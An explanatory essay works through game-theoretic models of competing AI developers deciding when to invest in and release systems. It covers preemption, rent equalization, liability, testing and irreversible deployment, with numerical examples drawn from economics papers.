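# Racing between safety-focused and commercial AI developers: preemption and the timing of release and investment

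## The decision and the two kinds of lab

An AI developer, or lab, has to choose when to invest in a new system and when to release it. The best dates for one lab depend on the dates its rivals choose, so timing is a problem in game theory. Economists developed the basic models in the 1980s to study when firms adopt new technology. Since late 2025, several papers have applied these models to AI, where a hasty release might harm people who never dealt with the lab.

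Suppose a lab's system would be better and safer after six more months of work, but a rival may release next month. Releasing today is worth 100 to the lab. Releasing in six months is worth 130 if the lab is still first, and 60 if the rival has beaten it. Economists discount later income because it is worth less today. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the 130 is worth about 122 now and the 60 about 57. The lab would therefore wait if it had no rival, but with a rival, waiting is better than releasing today only if the chance of being beaten is below roughly one in three.

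The lab's main reason to release early is that coming second would lower its payoff. Impatience adds little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a discount rate of only 0.25 percent a month, so a half-year delay reduces the present value of a payoff by about 1.5 percent. It therefore helps to separate two incentives. The standalone incentive is what the lab gains by releasing at a given date if no rival could move first (100 today, 122 in six months). The preemption incentive is the difference between the lab's payoff from moving first and its payoff if the rival does, here 100 minus 57, or 43. The lab that moves first is the leader and the other is the follower.

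The one-in-three figure is hard to estimate because the rival is making the same calculation, and its answer depends on what it expects the first lab to do.

The main American competitors at the frontier in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Gan lists all five as signatories of a White House accord on AI safety that September. They also compete with Chinese labs, including Moonshot AI. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 was positioned as a frontier product rather than a cheap substitute.

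### Three dates

Talk of an "AI race" tends to run together three dates that can lie many months apart.

A lab first commits money and compute. Gan uses "compute" to mean a lab's chips, data centers and electricity. Serving customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same supply of compute. The lab commits these resources before it knows how good the resulting model will be, and it can't easily take the money back.

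Later the lab reaches a capability internally, and outsiders may not hear of it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a fixed lag between having a capability and deploying it. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a lab can build before its rival responds.

Release is a separate decision, and it comes last. In *Better Late than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) argue that after a research breakthrough, a firm developing any new product must still decide how long to improve it before selling it. Longer development improves the product and raises profits, but delays them. A lab can also give different groups access at different times. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of AI and cybersecurity, the lab chooses whether to give defenders a new AI model before attackers can get it. This head start is the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent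 of simulated cases, but the inputs come from a procedure for eliciting estimates from language models, so the percentages deserve less trust than the idea of staggering access.

A lab can benefit from being first at more than one of these dates. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of first-mover advantage, meaning the extra market share or profit that comes from being first. Early users supply data that improves the model, and they find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits. Both of these advantages require a release, but a lab with better in-house models can also use them to build the next generation faster without releasing them.

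The models also differ on whether the harm comes from developing a system or deploying it. For Choi and colleagues, the danger comes from deployment, and a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that the hazard comes from developing the technology and not from using it. Gan includes both, with one hazard from training a stronger model and another from having it in use. A lab that postpones its release by six months while it continues training improves safety in Choi and colleagues' model but not in Fudenberg and Koh's. Anyone claiming that a lab "slowed down" therefore needs to specify whether it delayed development or release.

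### What makes a lab safety-focused

In the models, a commercial lab maximizes its own profit and counts only the harm it has to pay for. In Choi and colleagues' model, for example, an unsafe system can do enormous damage, and the firm is legally liable for part of it. A safety-focused lab can differ in its payoffs, by counting harm to others even when it isn't liable. It can also differ in its beliefs, by thinking its own system is safer than its rival's. These two differences can push a lab in opposite directions, though many discussions treat them as one trait.

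Suppose a disaster would do 200 units of harm, on the scale used above, and six months of work would cut its probability from 10 percent to 4. Waiting then reduces expected harm by 12. That adds 12 to the value of waiting for a lab that counts all the harm, but only 1.2 for a lab that expects to bear a tenth of it. Now suppose instead that the lab that counts all the harm puts the risk from its own system at 4 percent and the risk from its rival's at 10. If one of the two systems is about to come out first, the lab estimates that expected harm will be 12 lower if it is its own, which gives it a reason to hurry.

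Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this second quantity the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two labs' chances of producing a safe system, as the lab estimates them. Because a catastrophe in Tan's model harms both labs, even a selfish lab has a reason to keep a less careful rival from going first. A lab would not have this reason if its only exposure were liability for its own product.

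The premium also depends on the product of the two traits, so doubling the harm that the lab counts doubles the premium, from 12 to 24. Concern alone has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms care only about profit and a disaster hurts them by ending it. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms took any of society's losses into account, it would be easier to sustain pacing, which means holding capability to the rate at which safety advances. Knowing that a lab cares about safety is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

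The distinction between safety-focused and commercial labs does not divide real companies into two groups. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as claims to handle safety better than others would, and all three companies also sell products.

### Why a race over dates is not a prisoner's dilemma

When each lab's best choice depends on the other's, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. For the labs, cooperating means continuing to test, and defecting means releasing now. Whatever its rival does, a lab gets 1 more by releasing,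 so both release and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both kept testing.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a short calculation to dispute a common description of the AI race. Let W be the value of winning the race with a safe AI, D the harm from losing control of the AI, and q the probability of losing control. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides holding back and both sides building are equilibria.

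The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that both labs share one estimate of q. Suppose one lab's estimate is 2 percent and the other's is 20 percent. The first lab builds regardless of what the second does. The second would have held back if its rival had, but its rival is certain to build. In this model, the second lab's best response is to build as well, because the danger exists either way and it would rather not lose the race.

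Both games also reduce the decision to one simultaneous choice. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) defines a game of timing as one in which a player's strategy is a time to act. Payoffs depend on when players act, so being first in January with a poor system may be worth less than being first in June with a good one. Two well-known types are the preemption game, in which each player wants to go first, and the war of attrition, in which each hopes to outlast the other. Laraki and colleagues observe that firms introducing a new technology are in something like a preemption game, except that each also has a reason to wait, because a better product may earn more.

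The game "grab the dollar" is a simple example of preemption. A dollar lies between two players, and at every tick of a clock each may grab it. If only one player grabs, that player gets the dollar. If both grab, each loses a dollar. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player grabs with probability one half at every tick and expects to gain nothing, because the expected loss from grabbing at the same time cancels the expected gain from grabbing first.

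Because a timing game unfolds over time, players can also threaten each other, and a Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose lab A announces that if lab B releases early, A will release its own untested system the next day. If B does release early, A would lose 5 by retaliating and 2 by sticking to its plan. B gets 2 by holding back, 3 by releasing if A sticks to its plan, and 0 by releasing if A retaliates. If B believes the threat, it holds back, and neither lab can gain by changing its strategy alone. But once B has released, A would rather lose 2 than 5. Subgame perfection requires strategies to make sense from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. This rules out A's threat, so B releases. A promise of restraint passes the same test only if the lab would still want to keep it when it falls due.

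The time a lab has to respond to a rival also matters, and in practice it may be short. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, although release dates that close together can't show whether one release prompted the other.

### From technology adoption to AI

The economic research began with firms deciding when to install a cost-saving technology. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm that adopts before its rival takes profits from it, but the cost of adopting may fall for those who wait. The firms commit to their dates in advance and end up adopting at different times. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole let firms respond to each other's moves and found that, with two firms, the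 threat of preemption leaves leader and follower with equal profits. Dutta and colleagues then let the product improve while a firm waits, which is close to the problem an AI lab faces. In some of their markets, the later, better product earns more than the early one, and firms no longer rush to be first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The parameter e measures "enmity" between teams. When e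 = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it would now win with a riskier system, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with μ, because when capability decides the race, a team gains little by lowering its safety.

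Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everybody knows everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
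| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so it takes large risks exactly when the race is close. Weak teams take large risks when they know only their own capabilities.

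This supports secrecy only about how strong a rival is. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* considers news about whether a rival has stopped, and there prompt news helps. A lab can be willing to stop if it knows the other will see this and follow. If the news is slow enough, both labs can keep racing until disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out timing. Each team sets its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival's move or take extra time for testing. All the teams also want the same things to the same degree, so the model can't represent a safety-focused lab competing with a commercial one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a recent successor, adds market structure and finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. It too models a trade-off between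 speed and safety but doesn't let firms choose when to act.

The models of 2025 and 2026 include time again, but they differ in what a lab chooses. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) is closest to the opening example: quality grows with development time, the first firm to release gains an advantage, and both firms release earlier than would be best for society. Choi and colleagues use only two periods, and a lab chooses whether to deploy now or test first. In *Racing to Ruin* a lab chooses when to stop developing for good, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it can speed up or pause at any time. In Gan's model, labs choose a fixed share of compute for research, and that share determines when they arrive.

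Tan's model, first circulated in December 2025, takes its framework from the literature on when to make an irreversible investment, but its main results come from comparing the leader's and follower's payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan acknowledges this and leaves the optimal date of deployment to future research. The comparison shows when a lab would rather lead than follow, but working out how long the lab would have waited without a rival requires a model of the lab on its own.

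## When a lab would release if it had no rival

A lab with no rival still faces the trade-off between a better product and earlier profits, which Dutta and colleagues describe. Let q(t) be the quality of the system after t years of work, and suppose the lab earns q(t) on the day it releases. If the lab discounts future income at rate r, releasing after t years is worth exp(−rt) × q(t) today.

Suppose the lab delays the release by a moment. Quality rises at the rate q′(t), but the lab loses r × q(t) because all its income arrives later. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the lab should release when q′(t)/q(t) = r, that is, when the proportional gain from further work has fallen to the discount rate. Foresters apply the same rule to a single stand of trees, which they fell once the timber's value is growing no faster than the interest rate.

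*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* illustrates the rule with the quality curve q = 1 − exp(−t) and a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, and each year of work closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap.

| Years of development | Quality | Growth in quality, per year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 58% | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 16% | 0.708 |
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.715 |
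| 3 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.704 |

For this curve, q′/q equals 1/(exp(t) − 1). Setting that equal to 0.1 gives exp(t) = 11, so a lab that cares only about profit releases at ln 11, or about 2.40 years. Releasing six months earlier lowers the value from its peak by less than 2 percent, and releasing a full year earlier lowers it by about 8 percent, so a modest reward for haste could lead the lab to release much earlier.

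The release date also depends on how patient the lab is and how fast it works. At a discount rate of 3 percent, close to the one Gan assumes, the lab would release at 3.5 years. If development went twice as fast, it would release at about 1.5 years with a discount rate of 10 percent.

### Adding harm to the payoff

In the same example, a release does harm of (1 − q)², which is large for a crude system and vanishes for a perfect one. Give this harm a weight w in the lab's payoff, so that the lab earns q − w(1 − q)² on release. The rule stays the same, with this payoff in place of q. Writing x for the remaining gap 1 − q, it becomes

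2.1wx² + 1.1x = 0.1

and the release date is −ln x.

| Weight on harm (w) | Release date, in years | Quality at release | Harm before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.909 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 0.921 | 0.0062 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 0.929 | 0.0051 |
| 20 | 3.29 | 0.963 | 0.0014 |

A weight of w = 1 on harm could describe a commercial lab that pays for a small part of the harm, and w = 20 could describe a safety-focused lab. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* puts the best release date for society at 2.64 years. This date corresponds to w = 2 because the paper credits each of two firms with half the market's value but counts the harm from each release in full.

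Caring twenty times as much about harm delays release by only nine months because harm falls very quickly in this example, by 86 percent for each year of work. The lab with w = 20 waits less than eleven months longer than the pure profit-maximizer, and that wait removes five-sixths of the harm the profit-maximizer would have caused. Doubling the weight to 40 adds about three months. If safety improved more slowly than quality, the two labs' dates could be much further apart.

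### Release, test or never deploy

The example also assumes that the lab knows how much harm its system would do at every date. Usually a lab doesn't know whether its system is dangerous at all, and it waits partly to find out. (Uncertainty about demand is a separate reason to wait.) Choi and colleagues begin with a lab that has no rival and two periods in which to act. These are the letters in their model:

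- λ is the probability that the system is unsafe.
- L is what the lab has to pay if an unsafe system causes a catastrophe, which it does as soon as the lab deploys it. The unit is the profit from a safe system in one period.
- δ is the weight of second-period payoffs relative to first-period ones.
- β is the probability that a test detects an unsafe system. The test never condemns a safe one.

If the lab deploys in the first period, it learns for certain whether the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the lab pays L once and withdraws it. Otherwise it goes on selling. This plan is worth

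(1 + δ)(1 − λ) − λL.

The lab can instead spend the first period testing, and deploy in the second if the test finds nothing. That is worth

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

and if neither plan has a positive value, the lab never deploys.

Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period, an unsafe one creates a liability of 4, the two periods have equal weight, and the system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe. Deploying for one period would lose money, since 0.7 − 1.2 is −0.5, but deploying over two periods is worth 1.4 − 1.2, or 0.2. The lab earns money from a safe system in both periods but pays for an unsafe one only once, so release works as an experiment that the lab can end. If a test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, testing first is worth 0.46, which is more than releasing at once, so the lab waits. If the test catches only 40 percent, testing first is worth slightly less than zero, so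 the lab releases at once.

With the 80 percent test, the lab releases immediately if the risk is below 24 percent, tests first if it is between 24 and 56 percent, and never releases if it is higher. With the 40 percent test, the lab never finds it worthwhile to test first. It releases immediately if the risk is below 33 percent and never releases otherwise, as it would with no test available.

Weak tests do not change the lab's decision. Suppose the risk is at the level where immediate release just breaks even, so that 1 − λ equals λL/(1 + δ). Substituting this into the value of testing first shows that testing is worthwhile at that risk only if β is greater than δ/(1 + δ), a cutoff that equals one half when the periods count equally. If β is below the cutoff, releasing now is more profitable than testing first whenever testing first would be profitable. A lab that skips a weak test in this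 model is acting in its own interest, because it would give up a period's profit for a test that misses most of the danger.

The cutoff rises with δ. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, a test has to catch more than 75 percent of unsafe systems before it affects the decision. That implication is doubtful for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because the same disaster then counts three times as much in the second period as in the first, which makes an early disaster look better than a late one.

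### What liability would have to be

Society faces the same choice with different stakes. A safe system gives consumers a benefit C in each period on top of the lab's profit of 1, and a catastrophe does total damage D. The liability payment itself drops out, because it only moves money from the lab to others. For society, releasing at once is therefore worth

(1 + δ)(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD

and testing first is worth

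δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D].

Dividing both by 1 + C gives the lab's own two formulas, except that D/(1 + C) stands where L was. The lab therefore makes society's choice, at every level of risk and with every quality of test, if

L = D/(1 + C).

This is less than full liability. The lab receives only a share of the benefit from a safe system, so it should bear only the same share of the harm from an unsafe one. With damage of 12 and a consumer benefit of 2, the right liability is 4. Suppose the risk is again 30 percent and the test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems. Society does best if the lab tests first, which is worth 1.38, compared with 0.6 for immediate release. A liability of 1 would lead the lab to release at once, while a liability of 12, the full damage, would lead it never to deploy.

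The same calculation applies to a safety-focused lab that counts all of the damage as its own loss but otherwise considers only its own profit. Such a lab acts as if its liability were 12. To release when society would want it to, it also has to count what users lose while they wait.

The condition holds only if the lab and the regulator agree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society. An optimistic developer expects to pay less, so it is too willing to release even when it is charged for all the harm it does to others. In the example above, a lab that puts the risk at 10 percent releases at once under a liability of 4, even if the regulator is right that the risk is 30 percent. A regulator could charge optimists more, but it can't observe what a developer believes, and developers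 would pretend to be pessimists. The paper also considers a developer that can't pay more than its sales revenue. Damage beyond that cap doesn't affect the developer's decision, which is a serious limitation when the harm is a catastrophe.

Joshua Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds a different reason for partial liability. In the model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for flaws, and the bank may get early access to an AI model. Higher liability makes the bank repair more flaws, but the attacker expects this and hurries, so the extra spending on defense can exceed the harm it prevents.

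### If the harm cannot be undone

All of this assumes the lab can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Use can also be hard to reverse when the lab still controls the model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

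Choi and colleagues note that if a lab can't withdraw its system, the information from releasing it is worth nothing. The lab still learns the truth, but it can't act on it, and it pays for the harm in both periods. Putting this into their formulas, with the same liability of 4 and equal periods, changes the choice as follows:

| Can the lab withdraw? | Share of unsafe systems the test catches | Release at once if the risk is | Test first if the risk is |
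|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | below 24% | 24–56% |
| Yes | 40% | below 33% | never |
| No | 80% | below 12% | 12–56% |
| No | 40% | below 15% | 15–29% |

If the lab can't withdraw its product after release, the highest risk at which it is willing to release untested falls by roughly half. A weak test, such as one that catches 40 percent of unsafe systems, also becomes useful. It is useless to a lab that can withdraw its product, but this lab has no other way to find out in time that a system is unsafe.

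How long to wait then depends on where the information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will come, so it is best to adopt slowly at first, in the sectors where harm would be smallest, and speed up later. They also find that if the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology eventually calls for slower adoption. This is because they assume that damage grows with capability, as it might with misuse, and because faster growth makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay gives up relatively little. In the quality example above, by contrast, more development always makes the system safer. An AI lab therefore can't assume that another year of work is a precaution, because that depends on whether enough of the work goes into making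 the system safe.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and that wider use reveals it sooner. This favors fast adoption if adoption is reversible. With stakes equivalent to those in the example, full adoption is worthwhile up to a risk of one third, the same limit that Choi and colleagues' lab has when its test is too weak to matter. The one-third figure corrects a sign error in Gans's printed formula.

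If adoption is irreversible, a partial release can be best. Suppose a safe system gains 1 per period, an unsafe one loses 4 per period, and the risk that the system is unsafe is 20 percent. Releasing to everyone has an expected value of zero, as does waiting a period and then releasing to everyone without having learned anything. Releasing to half the market first is worth 0.2, because it has an even chance of exposing an unsafe system in time for the lab to withhold it from the other half.

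Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a limited release meant to produce information about risks. In their model, though, a limited release has no value if it can't be reversed, because they assume that an irreversible release leaves the lab no second decision to make. That assumption seems too strong, because a lab that can't withdraw a system from a hundred customers can still decide whether to release it to a hundred million.

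The extreme case is a failure that kills everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates when a single decision-maker should launch an AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of those now alive. Success would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so the main drawback of waiting is that about 2.5 percent of them would die each year before the launch. If the risk of a fatal launch starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. At 90 percent a year, it falls to 1.3 years because there is soon little risk left to remove. At 1 percent a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

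These delays would probably be longer if the calculation included future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay. Discounting also lengthens the delay, the opposite of its effect on a profit-maximizer. A 3 percent discount rate extends the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because it reduces the value of the centuries to be gained relative to the next few decades of ordinary life. In many of the cases it considers, the paper recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A lone decision-maker can do this safely because nobody can overtake it during the pause.

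## How the threat of a rival brings release forward

Fudenberg and Tirole consider two identical firms that can each adopt a new technology once. The technology gets cheaper over time, so each firm has a reason to wait, much as an AI lab does while its system improves. The first firm to adopt has the technology to itself until the other follows.

This model uses numbers from Steg (2016), *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, scaled up a hundredfold. The technology costs 100 today, and its price falls at a rate of 8 percent a year. A firm earns nothing until it adopts, 3 a year while it is the only adopter, and 1.2 a year once both have adopted. Both firms discount at 2 percent a year. The dates below follow from these numbers.

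### Leading and following

Once its rival has adopted, the follower can't be preempted, so it chooses a date as a lone firm would. Each year of waiting loses it 1.2 in revenue but saves it 10 percent of the price, because the price falls by 8 percent and delaying the payment reduces its present value by another 2 percent. The loss and the saving are equal when the price has dropped to 12, which takes 26.5 years, so the follower adopts then. Following is worth 28.3 in today's money, however early the leader moved.

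A firm that adopts immediately loses 3 because it pays the full price of 100. The value of leading then rises to a peak of 35.8 after 15 years, when the price is 30, and falls after that. A firm that was sure of going first would therefore wait 15 years.

Neither firm can be sure of that. Suppose firm A plans to adopt in year 15. Firm B can adopt slightly earlier, earn almost 35.8, and leave A with 28.3. If A anticipates this and plans an earlier date, B has the same reason to undercut that date. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date for as long as leading is worth more than following, back to year 7.2, when both are worth 28.3. Before then, a firm would rather let its rival go first. The first adoption therefore happens at year 7.2, the preemption date, almost eight years before the date the leader would have chosen.

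At year 15 the leader would have earned 7.5 more than the follower. In the race, it gives up all of that by buying the technology too early, at a price of 56 instead of 30. Economists call this rent equalization, where a rent is profit above what a firm could get from its next-best option. The follower gains nothing from the leader's loss, so the 7.5 is wasted from the firms' point of view, although customers may benefit from getting the technology sooner.

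The value of leading is still rising in year 7.2, so the leader would like to wait a little longer. It adopts only because its rival would adopt if it hesitated. But if both firms would adopt at the same moment, each would get only 3.3, so something has to keep them from colliding. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, solves this by dividing time into short periods, as in the game of grab the dollar. Let L be the value of leading, F the value of following and M the value of adopting together. As the periods shrink, each firm's chance of adopting in a given period approaches

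(L − F)/(L − M).

At the preemption date L equals F, so this probability is close to zero and collisions almost never happen, but it rises afterwards. If neither firm had adopted by year 10, each would adopt with a probability of about 23 percent in every period, so with very short periods a firm that waited would almost immediately lose the opportunity to adopt first. As the length of a period approaches zero, one firm adopts in year 7.2, and either firm is equally likely to be the one that does.

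The other firm then waits until year 26.5. It has already lost the race, so it no longer has to hurry.

### If the firms could commit to their dates

In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology*, the firms choose their dates in advance and can't change them. With the same numbers, the leader adopts in year 15 and keeps its extra profit:

| | First adoption | Second adoption | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
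|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to dates in advance | 15.0 years | 26.5 years | 35.8 | 28.3 |
| Firms can respond to each other | 7.2 years | 26.5 years | 28.3 | 28.3 |

The follower would still like to be the leader, but it can't gain by jumping ahead. If it adopts just before year 15, the other firm still adopts in year 15, as it has committed to do, instead of postponing to year 26.5. The follower then gets hardly any time as the only adopter and ends up with 22.2, less than the 28.3 it would have earned by following.

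The two models have the same technology and profits, so the eight-year gap between their first adoptions is due entirely to the firms' inability to commit. Preempting a rival is profitable because the rival changes its plans once it has lost the race.

Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, finds that identical firms adopt a new technology one after another, even when there are infinitely many of them. Staggered adoption dates alone are therefore not evidence of preemption or of differences between firms.

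Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, point out that Reinganum's assumption that firms commit to a date is equivalent to assuming they can't observe each other. A firm that can't see its rival move has nothing to respond to, so it can be committed to a date without a contract. Fudenberg and Tirole's model is therefore the better guide to AI labs' releases, which are public. Reinganum's may fit decisions that rivals don't see better, such as an internal training run.

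### When both firms wait

Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms can instead wait and adopt together at a late date.

In Steg's numerical example of this case, each firm now has an existing business that earns 0.6 a year, which it loses when its rival adopts the new technology. A sole adopter earns 2.2 a year instead of 3. If the firms race, the first adopts in year 13.1 and each firm gets 35.2. If they both wait until year 35, each gets 41.9.

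Neither firm can do better by adopting earlier than planned. After year 26.5, the price is low enough that the rival would follow immediately, so a firm that moved first would never have the technology to itself. Before then, the best date to adopt is year 22.9, which would give the firm 3.6 years alone with the technology. That is worth 41.0, slightly less than waiting. In the original example the same plan fails, because adopting together is never worth more than 28.3 and a firm could get 35.8 by adopting alone in year 15.

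Both outcomes are equilibria in the new example, and both firms do better if they both wait. According to Smirnov and Wait, Fudenberg and Tirole think the most reasonable equilibrium to expect is one that is better for everyone. That is plausible for two firms that understand each other well. But a firm that expects its rival to adopt in year 13 should race, so a little mistrust could be enough to prevent the better outcome.

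### The same calculation for an AI release

The lone lab in the earlier example released its system after 2.40 years. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* adds an identical rival to that example. The lab that releases first gets a share *a* of the market, and the other gets 1 − *a*. Each lab releases once, and its system's quality stays fixed from that day.

Write V(t) for the value today of a release after t years, before dividing the market:

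V(t) = exp(−0.1t) × (1 − exp(−t)).

Leading at date t is worth *a* × V(t). A follower gets a smaller share, but this reduces its payoff by the same proportion at every date, so its best date is still 2.40 years. At that date V is 0.715. The preemption date therefore solves

*a* × V(t) = (1 − *a*) × 0.715.

If the leader gets 60 percent of the market, following is worth 0.4 × 0.715, or 0.286. Leading is worth the same when V(t) is 0.286/0.6, or 0.477. V(t) is the quality times the discount factor, and it reaches that value after 0.72 years, when the quality is 0.512 and the discount factor is 0.931. The first release comes at that point, 20 months earlier than a lone lab would choose.

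| Leader's share | First release, in years | Quality at first release | Harm from first release | Payoff to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.358 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.350 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.322 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.286 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.215 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.143 |

Even a 51 percent share brings the first release forward by almost nine months, because releasing somewhat too early reduces a lab's earnings so little. Earlier release increases harm much faster than it reduces the labs' earnings. With a 60 percent share, each lab earns a fifth less than if both had released at 2.40 years and split the market evenly, but the first release does about 29 times as much harm as a lone lab's release.

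*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* states that both labs release at the preemption date, 0.72 years. This contradicts its own calculation, in which the follower's payoff comes from releasing at 2.40 years. If both labs released at the preemption date and split the market, each would get a payoff of 0.238, and either could do better by waiting to follow. In the consistent reading, as in Fudenberg and Tirole, one lab releases early and the other at 2.40 years. The paper itself gives this answer when it considers labs that develop at different speeds.

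With two labs and a 60 percent share, the model predicts a 20-month gap between releases, yet the paper treats clusters of releases as confirmation. It cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that preemption can produce clusters when there are more than two players, so the November releases don't rule preemption out. They might also have had a common cause, such as new chips becoming available to everyone at once.

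The paper also concludes that more competitors mean earlier releases. If the leader keeps 60 percent of the market and two followers get 20 percent each, the preemption date falls from 0.72 years to 0.28. But this assumes that a new competitor takes customers only from the follower. If it took them from both labs in proportion, the leader would have three sevenths of the market and the followers two sevenths each, and the date would stay at 0.72 years. With three or more labs, the followers may also race each other for second place, which the calculation leaves out. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalization does not extend to larger groups of firms.

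Commitment helps less here than in Reinganum's model. If both labs must fix their dates in advance and the leader's share is 60 percent, no pair of dates is stable. If one lab plans to follow at 2.40 years, the other wants to release just before then, and the first would rather release earlier still. In equilibrium each lab picks a date at random between 0.72 and 2.40 years, and each still expects to earn only 0.286. Half the time the first release comes within 0.86 years. In Reinganum's model the leader's advantage lasts only until its rival arrives, whereas here a lead of one day secures 60 percent of the market forever. Joint late release also fails in this example, because either lab could release a day early and keep the larger share.

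### How large is the first-mover advantage in AI?

The AI example therefore depends entirely on *a*. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* attributes the leader's larger share to developers' dependence on one company's tools, users' switching costs and brand recognition. It uses a share of 70 percent for illustration but doesn't estimate the actual share.

The assumption is stronger than it looks. With a 60 percent share, the leader keeps most of the market permanently even though its system has a quality of 0.51 and the follower's has 0.91. Some of the paper's examples suggest that a lead is less secure than that. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT on major benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" and moved resources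 away from planned products. The paper presents this response as a sign of racing, which it may be, but the response also suggests that OpenAI thought a better product could take its users away. Neither case shows how many users switched.

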